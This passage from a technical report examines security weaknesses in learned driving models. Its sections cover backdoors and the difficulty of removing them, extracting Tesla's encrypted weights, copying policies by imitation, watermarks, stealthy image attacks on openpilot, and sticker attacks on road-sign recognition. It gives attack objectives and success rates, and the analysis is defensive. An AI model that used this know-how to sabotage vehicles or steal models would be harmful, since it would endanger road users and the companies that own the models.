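*Comparing model versions* takes less effort. Engineers can run the old and new policies through the same scenes and investigate any unexpected difference, but the scenes have to include the trigger. Huawei's simulated tests covered 12,835 scenarios. If a trigger occurs in one scenario in a million, a random set of that size has about a 1.3% chance of including it. If both versions descend from the same compromised model, they may also fail in the same way and show no difference. Comparing the weights doesn't require the trigger, but Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models with a set of reference models, and much less well on large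 ones.

Engineers who find a backdoor have no reliable way to remove it without harming the rest of the model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because further training can weaken a backdoor without eliminating it. It is safer to go back to a version from before the corruption and retrain without the suspect material. A carmaker can do that only if it has kept the earlier weights and knows which data, simulator and reward code went into each release.

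## Extracting and copying a closed driving model

An attacker needs access to the training process to plant a backdoor, but may only need to buy the car to study the finished network, since it runs on board. The carmaker tries to keep the network unreadable, but an outsider can try to extract the weights from the car's computer, or observe how the network behaves and train a copy to imitate it. Researchers have come close to extracting the weights from Tesla's computers. Two experiments on copying used simple games.

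### Inside Tesla's computer in 2019

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese technology company Tencent, examines Tesla's driver assistance system on a Model S running 2018 software. The lab had found a way to take control of the Autopilot computer remotely, which Tesla has since blocked. Tesla had not encrypted the computer's software, so the lab could study it directly.

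One large network did most of the perception work, such as tracking vehicles and finding lanes. A separate, mostly rule-based program then decided how to drive. Because this design was modular, the lab's attacks are evidence about a learned perception network in a production car, but not about a reinforcement-learned policy.

The network was hard to analyse even with control of the computer. Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to 8-bit integers and built some layers in a private format, so the lab treated it as a black box, submitting images and reading the outputs. Each query took at least a second, so testing the effect of every pixel separately in a 1,280 × 960 image would have taken two weeks. Training a substitute network was also too slow.

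The lab settled on a search method that needs only the output score, and tested it on a small separate network that runs the wipers when the camera image suggests rain. The search found image changes that a person could hardly see, which raised the network's estimate of rain from 0.01 to 0.82.

Two attacks also worked in the physical world. A pattern on a television screen in front of the windscreen started the wipers, and a few small stickers on the road at a junction led the car into the oncoming lane while Autopilot was steering. Hiding a real lane marking was harder and took patches so conspicuous that the lab expected a driver to notice them. These attacks do not require control of the target car's computer, but the lab developed them by controlling its own car's computer, so access to one car can help someone attack another.

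The lab also steered the car with a gamepad through the compromised computer, but that bypassed the network altogether.

Tesla responded that drivers would not encounter such a screen in real life and can override the steering at any time. It added that its 2017 and 2018 updates had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad demonstration before Tencent Keen Security Lab reported it. The lab published these responses with its findings. The point about overriding is fair if the driver is watching. Tesla has since replaced both the computer and the software, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

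### The key to the weights

Tesla's later computers use chips of its own design and encrypted storage. *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023) summarizes a talk by researchers from the Technical University of Berlin who broke into one of these computers. They deliberately caused a hardware fault that gave them privileged access. They could then extract program code, user data and several keys, including one that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers.

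The attack requires physical possession of the car's computer. According to Aussiedlerbote's news report *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart*, an attacker has to remove the computer carefully and then put it back in the car together with the attack equipment. The researchers considered Tesla's security generally good and told drivers not to worry. That advice is reasonable, but the need for physical possession is less reassuring for Tesla, because someone who wants the model needs only one computer, perhaps from a wrecked car, if other cars run the same software.

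In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues extended the work to Hardware 4, the computer that Tesla introduced in 2023. Much the same attack succeeded about once in every 206 attempts on the one chip they measured, and they found no new protection against it. Hardware 4 was already in cars before the talk in December 2023, so the lack of new protection does not mean that Tesla ignored the earlier findings.

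Their slides also explain how Tesla protects the weights:

1. The car downloads the weights in encrypted form and requests the key that opens them.
2. Tesla's server encrypts that key for the individual computer and signs the message.
3. A coprocessor in the car checks the signature and recovers the key. It then encrypts the key again, using a secret tied to the chip, and stores it.
4. When the network is needed, the computer decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory. The readable weights never leave that area.

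The researchers judged some of the secrets in this system to be exposed and others not.

| Secret | Purpose | Can an attacker extract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Board key | Identifies the computer to Tesla's servers | Yes |
| Weight encryption key | Opens the network's weights | Yes |
| Storage key | Protects data on the storage chips | Uncertain |
| Root keys of the chip | Protect or generate the other keys | Apparently not |

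The weight encryption key is exposed because a readable copy passes through the coprocessor's memory at step 3. The root keys stay in parts of the hardware where software can use them but not read them. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend handling other keys the same way wherever possible.

The slides do not report that anyone decrypted the weights. An attacker with readable weights would still have to reconstruct the network's structure, its number format and the processing of the camera images. Tencent Keen Security Lab had trouble with some of this even on the older computer. Someone who succeeded could run the network on their own machines and calculate the effect of every pixel at once, instead of waiting two weeks. This applies whether Tesla trained the network by imitation or by reward, since the same key would decrypt the weights in either case.

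According to Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot*, the researchers told Tesla about the vulnerability before the 2023 talk, and Tesla did not answer the German magazine *Der Spiegel*'s enquiry about it.

Tesla has since acted against another kind of tampering. In April 2026, Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reported that Tesla was disabling Full Self-Driving on cars with a plug-in device that unlocks the feature where regulators have not approved it. The devices cost around €500 and do not extract the model. Tesla can evidently detect some tampering in a connected car and withdraw the feature, but this would be harder with a computer on a workbench.

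### Theft and outside scrutiny

According to Kühnapfel and colleagues, the access threatens Tesla's trade secrets, above all the weights, and could help people develop attacks on the network, but it also lets outsiders look for privacy violations, investigate crashes and test safety claims. On the computer from the 2023 work, the researchers recovered GPS data and a deleted video. They also found a hidden "Elon mode", in which the car stops requiring the driver to hold the wheel regularly. A regulator would presumably want to know about this mode, because the system's safety depends on supervision.

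A court case in Miami shows how much crash data can matter. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran off the end of a road in Florida and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes a dispute over the car's recording. The car sent the recording to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla later told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the recording. In October 2024 a hacker known as greentheonly, who also supplied hardware to the Berlin researchers, found it within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

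The recording shows the car detecting a vehicle about 52 m ahead and then a pedestrian about 35 m ahead, while planning a path through the parked vehicle. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the car's speed as roughly 100 km/h, at which it would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Both sides needed the recording to make their case. The victims' lawyers argued that the system had failed to warn the driver, who was looking for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that the driver would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

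In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, with damages of $243 million. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay for retrieving them. The verdict was still under appeal in July 2026, when 凤凰网 reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia wanted the court to overturn it or reduce the punitive damages.

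This route to crash data may be closing. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that the data from a similar crash could not be recovered today because Tesla has tightened its controls. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on another fatal crash. Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was engaged but contain redactions. Engagement alone does not establish whether the system caused the crash, and outsiders have to rely on Tesla for the redacted information.

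Still, Tesla could in principle give investigators a car's recordings and keep the model's weights secret, because it encrypts the weights with a separate key. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with searching the network for weaknesses, because a researcher and an attacker need much the same access. A carmaker could let independent testers run the model on its own premises, but the testers would have to trust that it matched the version in customers' cars.

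### Copying a policy by watching it

The second way to obtain a model is to train one by imitation learning, with the closed policy instead of a human driver providing the demonstrations. The copier does not need the original reward, the simulator or the carmaker's training data, so the method also appeals to a commercial rival.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tried this in CartPole, a standard exercise in which a policy moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They copied policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms, using the same imitation method each time and without trying to identify the algorithm. The attacker saw the policy's observations, actions and rewards, and could practise in a replica of the environment.

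To test whether the copies were useful, the researchers slightly changed observations so that a copy chose a different action, then made the same changes to the original policy's observations. The table gives the average number of steps per 500-step run at which a change also altered the original's action.

| Algorithm behind the original | 1,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 5,000 observations |
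|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO2 | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

An attacker who watched just ten full runs could mislead the original model at about a third of its steps. Watching less made the attack much weaker, especially against DQN. However, more observations may have made a copy easier to fool as well as more like the original, and the counts don't separate these two effects.

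A second test used the copies to decide when to interfere. On average, 6 to 11 interferences per run eliminated nearly all of the policies' reward, and copies made from 1,000 observations did almost as well as those made from 5,000. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the experiment assumed that every interference would succeed, and a cart that keeps moving in one direction drops its pole after about ten steps anyway.

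### Identifying the training algorithm

In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) added a step before copying a model, which was to infer the algorithm used to train it. Different algorithms tend to produce policies that behave differently, so they trained a classifier to identify the algorithm from a sequence of up to 200 actions. They trained 50 example policies with each of five algorithms in both CartPole and the Atari game Pong.

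In CartPole the classifier was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, but only 54% for one algorithm, ACER. It did better in Pong, where a policy has more actions to choose from. The researchers split the recorded sequences at random, so the test probably included sequences from policies that were also in the training data, which would inflate the measured accuracy. But the classifier still averaged 72% to 80% on CartPole policies with different training settings or an extra network layer, so it had apparently learned patterns that carry over to other policies.

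They then copied the policy using generative adversarial imitation learning. This method trains one network to act as the copy and a second to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the original's. The copy improves by learning to produce behaviour that the second network classifies as the original's. The researchers repeated the process until the copy earned as much reward as the original.

To measure fidelity, they compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same state:

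D = KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the original's and the copy's probabilities, and KL is the same measure of difference that Huawei uses in its training. If the original pushes left 90% of the time and the copy 80%, D is about 0.02. For a PPO policy in CartPole, D was below 0.05 in 97% of states. A separate policy trained from scratch with PPO often behaved quite differently, so the similarity came from the copying and not just from the shared algorithm.

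The choice of algorithm still mattered. When the original used ACER and the copier used PPO, the copy never earned as much reward as the original. Behzadan and Hsu succeeded without knowing the original's algorithm, but their copy only had to be good enough to build attacks on, which may be easier than matching the original's performance.

Chen and colleagues used copies of Pong policies to build changes to the game image, then tried those changes on the original policies. The success rate was higher when the copy used the same type of algorithm as the original. However, they compared the copies with policies trained by other algorithms, not with policies trained independently by the same algorithm. Some or all of the gain may therefore have come from identifying the algorithm, in which case an attacker who already knew it could skip the copying.

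### From a balanced pole to a car

Copying a driving model can work when the copier has the right data. The camera-based network in *DriveZero*, for example, learned by reproducing another policy's paths. But its developers had both the images and the corresponding paths, which an outsider would normally lack.

| Observer | What they can record | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of a following car | The target's motion and the nearby traffic | Its camera images, route, planned path and internal state |
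| Owner with extra cameras | Similar images, the chosen route and the car's motion | The exact images, the planned path and the internal state |
| Someone who controls the car's computer | Images and network outputs, as in the 2019 Tesla study | Possibly little, but they may be able to take the weights instead |

A copy can fail when the copier lacks information that the original model uses. Suppose half of the cars at a fork steer 10 degrees left and half steer 10 degrees right because they have different destinations. If the copier doesn't know the routes and trains a network to predict the average angle, the copy will drive straight at the divider. Internal state that the copier can't see causes a similar problem. A car may slow down for a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a van, while the copier sees only a car braking beside a van. Chen and colleagues suggest that the copier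 can use what is observable and ignore the rest, but they did not test this.

The car's motion also reflects the software that runs after the network. If a safety rule overrides the planned path, someone copying the model sees the resulting path without knowing that the network had planned a different one. This hardly matters to someone planning hostile driving, who wants to know how the whole car reacts to a cut-in. It matters much more for a camera attack, which exploits the network's sensitivity to particular pixels, because a copy can respond like the original in ordinary scenes and still have different sensitivities.

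Someone copying a model on the road also has to wait for useful examples. One car driving eight hours a day would need 27 years to record as much as Huawei's 80,000 hours, while a hundred cars would need about 100 days. A copy might need less data, since a single policy is more consistent than thousands of human drivers, but a general copy still looks like a project for a company. An individual could more plausibly copy one behaviour, such as the response to a cut-in. If someone could stage a cut-in every five minutes, a thousand examples would take about 83 hours.

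A copy that matches the original in 97% of states may differ in the 3% where a crash is likely, and ordinary driving offers few chances to check because those states are rare. The copy can also drift, like any policy trained by imitation. DAgger requires the expert to label new situations, which a car on the road cannot do. A computer under the copier's control could, if it accepts images as the Tesla computer did in 2019. Breaking into the computer may therefore make a good copy possible even when the weights stay encrypted.

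Identifying the algorithm would be difficult too. Chen and colleagues needed 250 example policies for each game, which are easy to produce for CartPole but not for a commercial driving model. Their classifier also chooses among known algorithms, and they say that handling models that combine several methods is an open problem. A post-trained policy would probably raise the same difficulty.

### Encryption, randomness and watermarks

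Encrypting the weights stops someone from obtaining them by copying files off a storage chip. The car must decrypt the weights to drive, so the protection also depends on the hardware that handles the keys. Keeping every key in a part of the chip that software cannot read would close the gap that the Berlin researchers found. If the weight key leaks, a carmaker can change it in an update, but this will not help for long if an attacker can extract the next key in the same way. A new key also does not protect weights that someone has already decrypted.

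None of this prevents copying by observation. One possible defence against that is to make the policy less predictable. Behzadan and Hsu propose choosing at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best one:

allowed actions = every a for which Q(best) − Q(a) ≤ Ω

Q is the policy's estimate of the total reward after an action, and Ω is the largest loss of reward the designer will accept. If gentle braking has a Q of 10, holding speed 9.8 and hard braking 4, an Ω of 0.5 allows only the first two. The idea was proposed without a test. A copier could presumably learn the mixture of actions from repeated examples, and a car that brakes in one run but not the next is harder for its engineers to check.

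Chen and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns of use, also without testing the idea. This might work for a model on a company's servers, but it seems less promising for a car, where someone copying the model can drive normally and record the results.

A watermark is meant to help the owner prove theft. The owner trains the policy to respond in a preset way to a few situations that never occur in normal use, much like a harmless backdoor. If a suspect model responds the same way, it probably came from the original. Chen and colleagues trained nine watermarked policies in CartPole, three with each of three algorithms, and tested whether copying preserved the watermark. The copies performed as well as the originals in the normal game but did not reproduce the watermark, because the copier had never seen the situations that trigger it.

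A watermark is therefore more useful against someone who takes the weights than against someone who copies the behaviour. A thief might still weaken it by training the model further, which can also weaken a backdoor. To check for the watermark, the owner also has to present the special situations to the suspect model. If that model is running in a competitor's car, the owner may first have to break into the car's computer.

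These protections can fail, so a carmaker would be unwise to make road safety depend on keeping the weights secret. The openpilot developers cannot rely on secrecy, because they publish their driving model.

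## Attacks on openpilot and on road-sign recognition in cars on sale

Because openpilot's driving model is public, researchers can calculate an attack directly from its weights. Most carmakers keep their models secret, so an attacker usually must use a transfer attack. Published attacks succeed far more often against openpilot than against the road-sign recognition in ordinary cars, but secrecy only partly explains the difference.

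### What openpilot controls

The American company comma.ai sells a $999 device that owners mount on the windscreen and connect to the car's control network. It contains cameras and a computer that runs openpilot. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese trade report, openpilot steers and controls speed in some cars, while in others it only keeps the car in its lane and the factory cruise control handles following and braking. A camera in the device checks whether the driver is distracted.

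By 2026 openpilot supported more than 325 car models and had over 30,000 users. Its fleet is much smaller than Huawei's, but outsiders can study openpilot much more easily.

### Imitation inside a simulator

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for openpilot that amounts to on-policy imitation. The policy drives in a simulator and, over many rounds, learns to copy a recommended action in situations that its own driving has produced. The method resembles reinforcement learning in that the policy experiences the consequences of its own actions, but the policy receives no reward.

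The simulator is a world model, which generates the next camera images and also recommends an action. A companion blog post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model* explains where the recommendation comes from. Suppose the simulated car has drifted half a metre to the left of the human driver's recorded path. With only past images to go on, the world model would have imitation learning's usual difficulty in recovering. The developers therefore also give it images from later in the recorded drive. Once it has information about where the car should end up, it can predict a path back. The policy doesn't receive the later images and has to learn the same correction without them:

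minimise the average of difference( π(oₜ), aₜ* ), where oₜ comes from the policy's own simulated driving

Here π(oₜ) is the policy's action and aₜ* is the action the world model recommends. The method resembles DAgger, with the world model in place of the human expert. In training, openpilot's policy scores best when it matches recommendations that ultimately derive from human driving, whereas training on a reward could lead it to a manoeuvre that no human had demonstrated.

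comma.ai introduced this training in stages. *openpilot 0.10*, released in August 2025, was the first version to use the world model's recommendations, but its training images still came from an older simulator that warped recorded frames. *openpilot 0.11*, released in March 2026, takes both images and recommendations from a world model with 2 billion parameters, which comma.ai trained on about 42,000 hours of driving video.

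The older simulator could show only small departures from the recorded path. Its images also had flaws that revealed how far the car had moved from that path, and the policy learned to use those flaws as a shortcut. So a policy can exploit its simulator even when it is trained without a reward.

In version 0.10, end-to-end speed control was still an experimental option. Version 0.11 continues to estimate the position of the vehicle ahead, partly as a fallback for the end-to-end policy, so an error in that estimate may still matter. The most thorough attack on openpilot exploits this kind of error.

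### Making the gap look bigger

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), Zhou, Chen and colleagues made openpilot overestimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, so that it accelerated when it should have slowed down. They assumed an attacker who knows the software in full and can alter the camera images before the network receives them. In the experiments, a malicious software update provided this access. They presented the work at the ASIA CCS security conference in 2025.

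An attacker with this much access could tamper with the accelerator command directly, but altering the images can also mislead an emergency braking system that uses the same camera. With that system on, direct tampering caused a collision in 20.3% of simulated drives, and altered images did so in 82.6%.

In simplified form, the attack solves this problem for each new image:

maximise (growth in the predicted gap) − λ · (size of the image change)

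The weight λ determines how much the attacker values stealth. The attack makes the predicted gap grow gradually because a sudden jump would be easier to detect. It alters only pixels within the outline of the vehicle ahead and keeps the changes within the range of sensor error that the software allows for. No pixel value changed by more than 1.5% of its range, and the 30 people in a user study found the changes almost imperceptible.

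The main tests used openpilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator. The car approached a slower vehicle at 60 mph from 75 m away, and each row of the table covers 1,000 drives.

| Protection | Drives ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Driver and command checks, no emergency braking | 82.6% |
| Driver, command checks and emergency braking that uses the altered images | 82.6% |
| Driver, command checks and emergency braking with its own camera | 48.7% |

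The attack began only when the car was close to the vehicle ahead and travelling faster than it. When the same kind of image change was made at random moments, with no protection in place, it caused a collision in only 3.5% of drives. Good timing made the attack far more effective, as it did in the SUMO experiments.

### The driver and the brakes

The driver in these tests was a computer model that braked hard 2.5 seconds after a warning, a visible problem such as unexpected acceleration, or a gap of less than one car length. A car closing at 25 mph covers a car length of 4.5 m in 0.4 seconds, so a driver who waited for the gap to get that small would react far too late. An attentive human would presumably become uneasy much sooner, while a distracted one might take longer than 2.5 seconds to react. The 82.6% therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the driver.

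The command checks copy those in openpilot's hardware. They block acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s², but they don't assess whether a permitted command suits the traffic, so gentle acceleration towards a slower vehicle passes. The braking limit reduces the danger from false braking, but also means openpilot needs about 103 m to stop a car from 60 mph.

Emergency braking that used its own camera activated in every drive and prevented about half of the collisions. In the rest, it activated too late because the car had already gradually closed the gap. Some models lose their factory emergency braking when openpilot is installed, so not every owner has this protection.

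Zhou and colleagues also tried adding radar, which reduced the error in the estimated distance but did not prevent the collisions. The software takes a weighted average of the radar and camera estimates. With equal weights, a radar reading of 30 m and a camera estimate of 46 m from the altered images give 38 m, which is still 8 m too far.

Four methods of cleaning up the images did no better: adding random noise, compressing the image, reducing the number of colours and smoothing out fine detail. Any setting that weakened the attack also made openpilot crash in normal driving, and the attack still succeeded every time at the settings that kept normal driving safe. The researchers did not test adversarial training, which might work better but would take more effort.

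The researchers tested the attack on a real car, a 2020 Lexus with a comma.ai device. On the road, the altered images increased the estimated distance by an average of 15.3 m. For a collision test, they built a dummy car from plastic pipe, attached a picture of a car's rear and moved it with two small robots. Without the attack, the Lexus followed the dummy at a safe distance. With the attack, it hit the dummy even though emergency braking activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, which would leave most drivers too little time to react.

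The real-car test makes the simulated results more credible, at least for openpilot 0.8.9. That version predates comma.ai's use of simulators to train speed control, so the success rates may not apply to current versions.

### Patches on the road and later tests

Researchers had already attacked openpilot's lane keeping with a patterned patch on the road surface, which does not require access to the car's computer. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reproduced this attack in a simulator at 20 m/s (45 mph). The patch pushed the car 0.8 to 1.2 m sideways. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so most deviations in that range would take it out of its lane. The paper's defence, which takes account of the uncertainty in the network's predictions, reduced the deviation considerably but did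 not eliminate it.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested a later version of openpilot, 0.9.7, in simulation. They inserted errors into the network's output, matching their size to the errors that patches had caused in earlier work. The test therefore shows how the rest of the system handles such errors, but not whether a patch could still cause them in the newer network.

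False readings still caused dangerous steering and speed control. Steering attacks were particularly hard to counter, although highly alert drivers prevented noticeably more accidents. Basic protections, such as emergency braking with independent sensors, sometimes worked better than a machine-learning defence. Chen and colleagues also found that protections can conflict with each other, so adding another does not necessarily make the car safer. Even without an attack, openpilot sometimes braked hard only when already very close to the vehicle ahead.

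### Crashes without an attacker

*NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into openpilot in September 2026. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes, which killed three people and injured 11. Openpilot may have failed to respond to stationary, slow-moving or merging vehicles in these crashes. 汽车商业评论 notes that a device may be switched on without openpilot controlling the car, so openpilot's role is not yet established.

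Nothing in the reports suggests an attack. But the suspected failure is similar to the one Zhou and colleagues caused on purpose, and an investigator with only the wreckage might struggle to tell them apart. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), comma.ai warns that stationary vehicles in the lane may affect cruise control, and that openpilot limits how hard it brakes.

Anyone can modify openpilot's public code, and some of the crashes may have involved modified versions. In what appears to be one of the fatal cases, a Toyota running a version called FrogPilot hit a parked police car in Louisiana, and two passengers died. When comma.ai fixes a weakness, the maintainers of these versions have to adopt the fix too, and comma.ai's own tests provide little evidence about software that someone else has changed.

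### Road signs and four cars on sale

Secret models are harder to test, but researchers can still put an altered sign in front of a car and watch what the car displays. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that signs made without access to the car's model consistently fooled one commercial car, though that car could be an exception.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) therefore tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The cars were four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers did not say which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

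The researchers chose three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, that use stickers to hide a sign from a camera. In these transfer attacks, they computed each sticker pattern on two public image-recognition models, then applied it to a real stop sign or 25 mph sign. One of the four cars recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised only one, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two models, that made 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when it should have.

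The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, which both involved the same car's recognition of stop signs, they worked in all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the three attacks were transferred to other models.

The original success rates poorly predicted which attack would work on a real car. RP₂ had the lowest rate, at 18.9%, but one version fooled the vulnerable car every time. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original tests, but it failed against all four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. They recreated all three attacks because no code was available. On public models, their versions worked about as well as the originals or better, so errors in recreating the attacks probably don't explain the failures.

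Some of the 28 combinations might occasionally succeed, because an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing in all three drives. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because it counts every sale by five brands when they tested only four models, each from a different brand.

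The test measured what appeared on the dashboard, not how the car drove. In a car that only displays speed limits, an attentive driver can still read the real sign. The danger is greater if the car adjusts its own speed or the driver relies on the display.

### Why one clear view can be enough

The original papers' results differ from those on real cars partly because of what the papers measured. They mostly counted how often a model missed the sign in individual camera frames, but a car needs to recognise the sign only once before reaching it if it stores the result.

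Wang and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present and discarded it only after passing that place. Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorisation*. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detected object for no more than about three seconds.

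Spatial memorisation makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker that hides a stop sign 90% of the time has to work on all 20 occasions:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%

A fake sign that fools the car only 10% of the time has to work just once:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

In reality, successive camera frames are not independent, because a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Wang and colleagues therefore base the number of chances on how long the car takes to store a sign:

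number of chances = detection distance / (speed × time needed to store the sign)

If the car can detect a sign from 50 m away and needs one second to store it, it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about four at 30 mph. A sticker that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign for the whole approach in about 10% of drives at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The slow rooftop tests may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be at normal speeds.

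The researchers used this approach to reassess the three attacks on public models, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The transfer figures are averages over six target models.

| Hiding attack | White-box, average per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
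| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one range of distances. In the white-box test, for example, FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames at less than 5 m, but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 m. A car with spatial memorisation would almost certainly have stored the sign before it got close.

The effect is reversed for fake signs. Measured frame by frame in the white-box test, SIB was about three times as good at hiding signs as at faking them. Over the whole approach, however, its fakes succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 45.1% for hiding. As a transfer attack, its fakes succeeded 64.2% of the time and its hiding attack 12.4%. Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on the real cars, so the 64.2% rate for fakes can't be assumed to apply to them. Fake signs still look like the more worrying threat, particularly for a car that brakes in response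 to them.

Spatial memorisation can't explain all of the attacks' failures. The one car without it resisted all six hiding attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models must also matter, but outsiders can't examine the models to find out how.

### What secrecy buys

The difference between openpilot's 100% and the 6.67% for road signs can't be attributed to secrecy alone, because the attack methods, tasks and measures of success also differed. Zhou and colleagues altered images inside the car's computer and adjusted them for each new frame. Wang and colleagues used printed stickers that had to work from every distance.

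The results on public models better show how much knowing the model helps an attacker, although the white-box and transfer tests used different target models. Over the whole approach, that knowledge seems to have helped SIB a great deal, as its success rate was 45.1% in the white-box test and 12.4% in transfer. RP₂ and FTE did better as transfer attacks. This may be because the transfer figures average several models. An attack that always fools one model and never fools another averages 50%, whereas one that fools both in half of the frames will usually fail somewhere along the approach.

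Secrecy forces an attacker to experiment. If each new sticker had an independent one in 15 chance of working, ten stickers would give about a 50% chance of finding at least one that works. Each attempt means printing a pattern and driving past it, which is slow but practical for someone who owns the car. But the actual successes were concentrated in one car model, so an attacker might quickly find a working sticker for that model and never find one for another.

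Although the average success rate was low, owners of the vulnerable car model are still at risk, because its stop-sign recognition failed against two of the six stickers. Keeping the recognition model secret also offers only temporary protection if attackers could extract it from the hardware.

Secrecy also makes defence harder. With openpilot, Zhou and colleagues could trace an error from the image to the accelerator and test several defences along the way. Wang and colleagues could tell the manufacturer of the vulnerable car which stickers worked, but not why. The manufacturer can investigate, but outsiders will struggle to check whether a fix works against anything beyond the stickers already reported.

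These attacks caused errors in perception, such as a wrong distance or a missing sign. None targeted a policy trained by reward, and openpilot's current driving policy is trained by imitation, so the experiments don't show whether reward training would make such errors more or less dangerous. They suggest that a separate source of information is valuable however the policy was trained. Emergency braking with its own camera prevented about half of the collisions, even though the attacker had full knowledge of openpilot's software.

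## Mobileye: fixed safety rules around a learned policy

Emergency braking acts only at the last moment. Mobileye, the Israeli supplier, also limits a driving policy's decisions much earlier, for example by requiring the car to keep a calculated distance from the one ahead. Its researchers first argued for fixed limits in a 2016 paper that also used reinforcement learning. These limits can block many bad decisions, but only if the sensors detect the traffic roughly accurately.

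### Why a penalty for crashing may not be enough

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that reward alone cannot make a policy safe from very rare crashes. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 1 for completing an overtaking manoeuvre and −1 for staying behind. A cautious policy that completes 90% of its attempts and never crashes averages 0.8. A bolder policy completes 99% but crashes once in 10,000 attempts. It averages 0.98 before any crash penalty, so training selects it unless that penalty exceeds 1,800 (0.18/0.0001).

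In general, a crash with probability p and penalty r lowers the average reward by pr. The other rewards lie between −1 and 1, so r has to be about 1/p for the crash to matter. This makes the total reward vary enormously from drive to drive:

variance ≈ p · r² ≈ p · (1/p)² = 1/p

If p is 10⁻⁹, the penalty and the variance are both about 10⁹. Training has to estimate the average reward from a sample of drives. Almost no samples include a crash, but in those that do, the penalty far outweighs all the other rewards. Estimating the average to within about 0.1 would take some 10¹¹ drives. The usual way to reduce the variance is to subtract a typical reward from each result, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the typical reward would be just as hard to estimate.

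Imitation learning has a similar problem. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a simple network that learns from labelled examples. Common situations often have several correct answers, and the resulting noise makes it harder to learn from rare ones. In their model, learning a case with probability p takes at least about 1/(d·p²) examples, where d is the number of inputs, so a case half as common needs four times as much data.

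### Making crashes common in training

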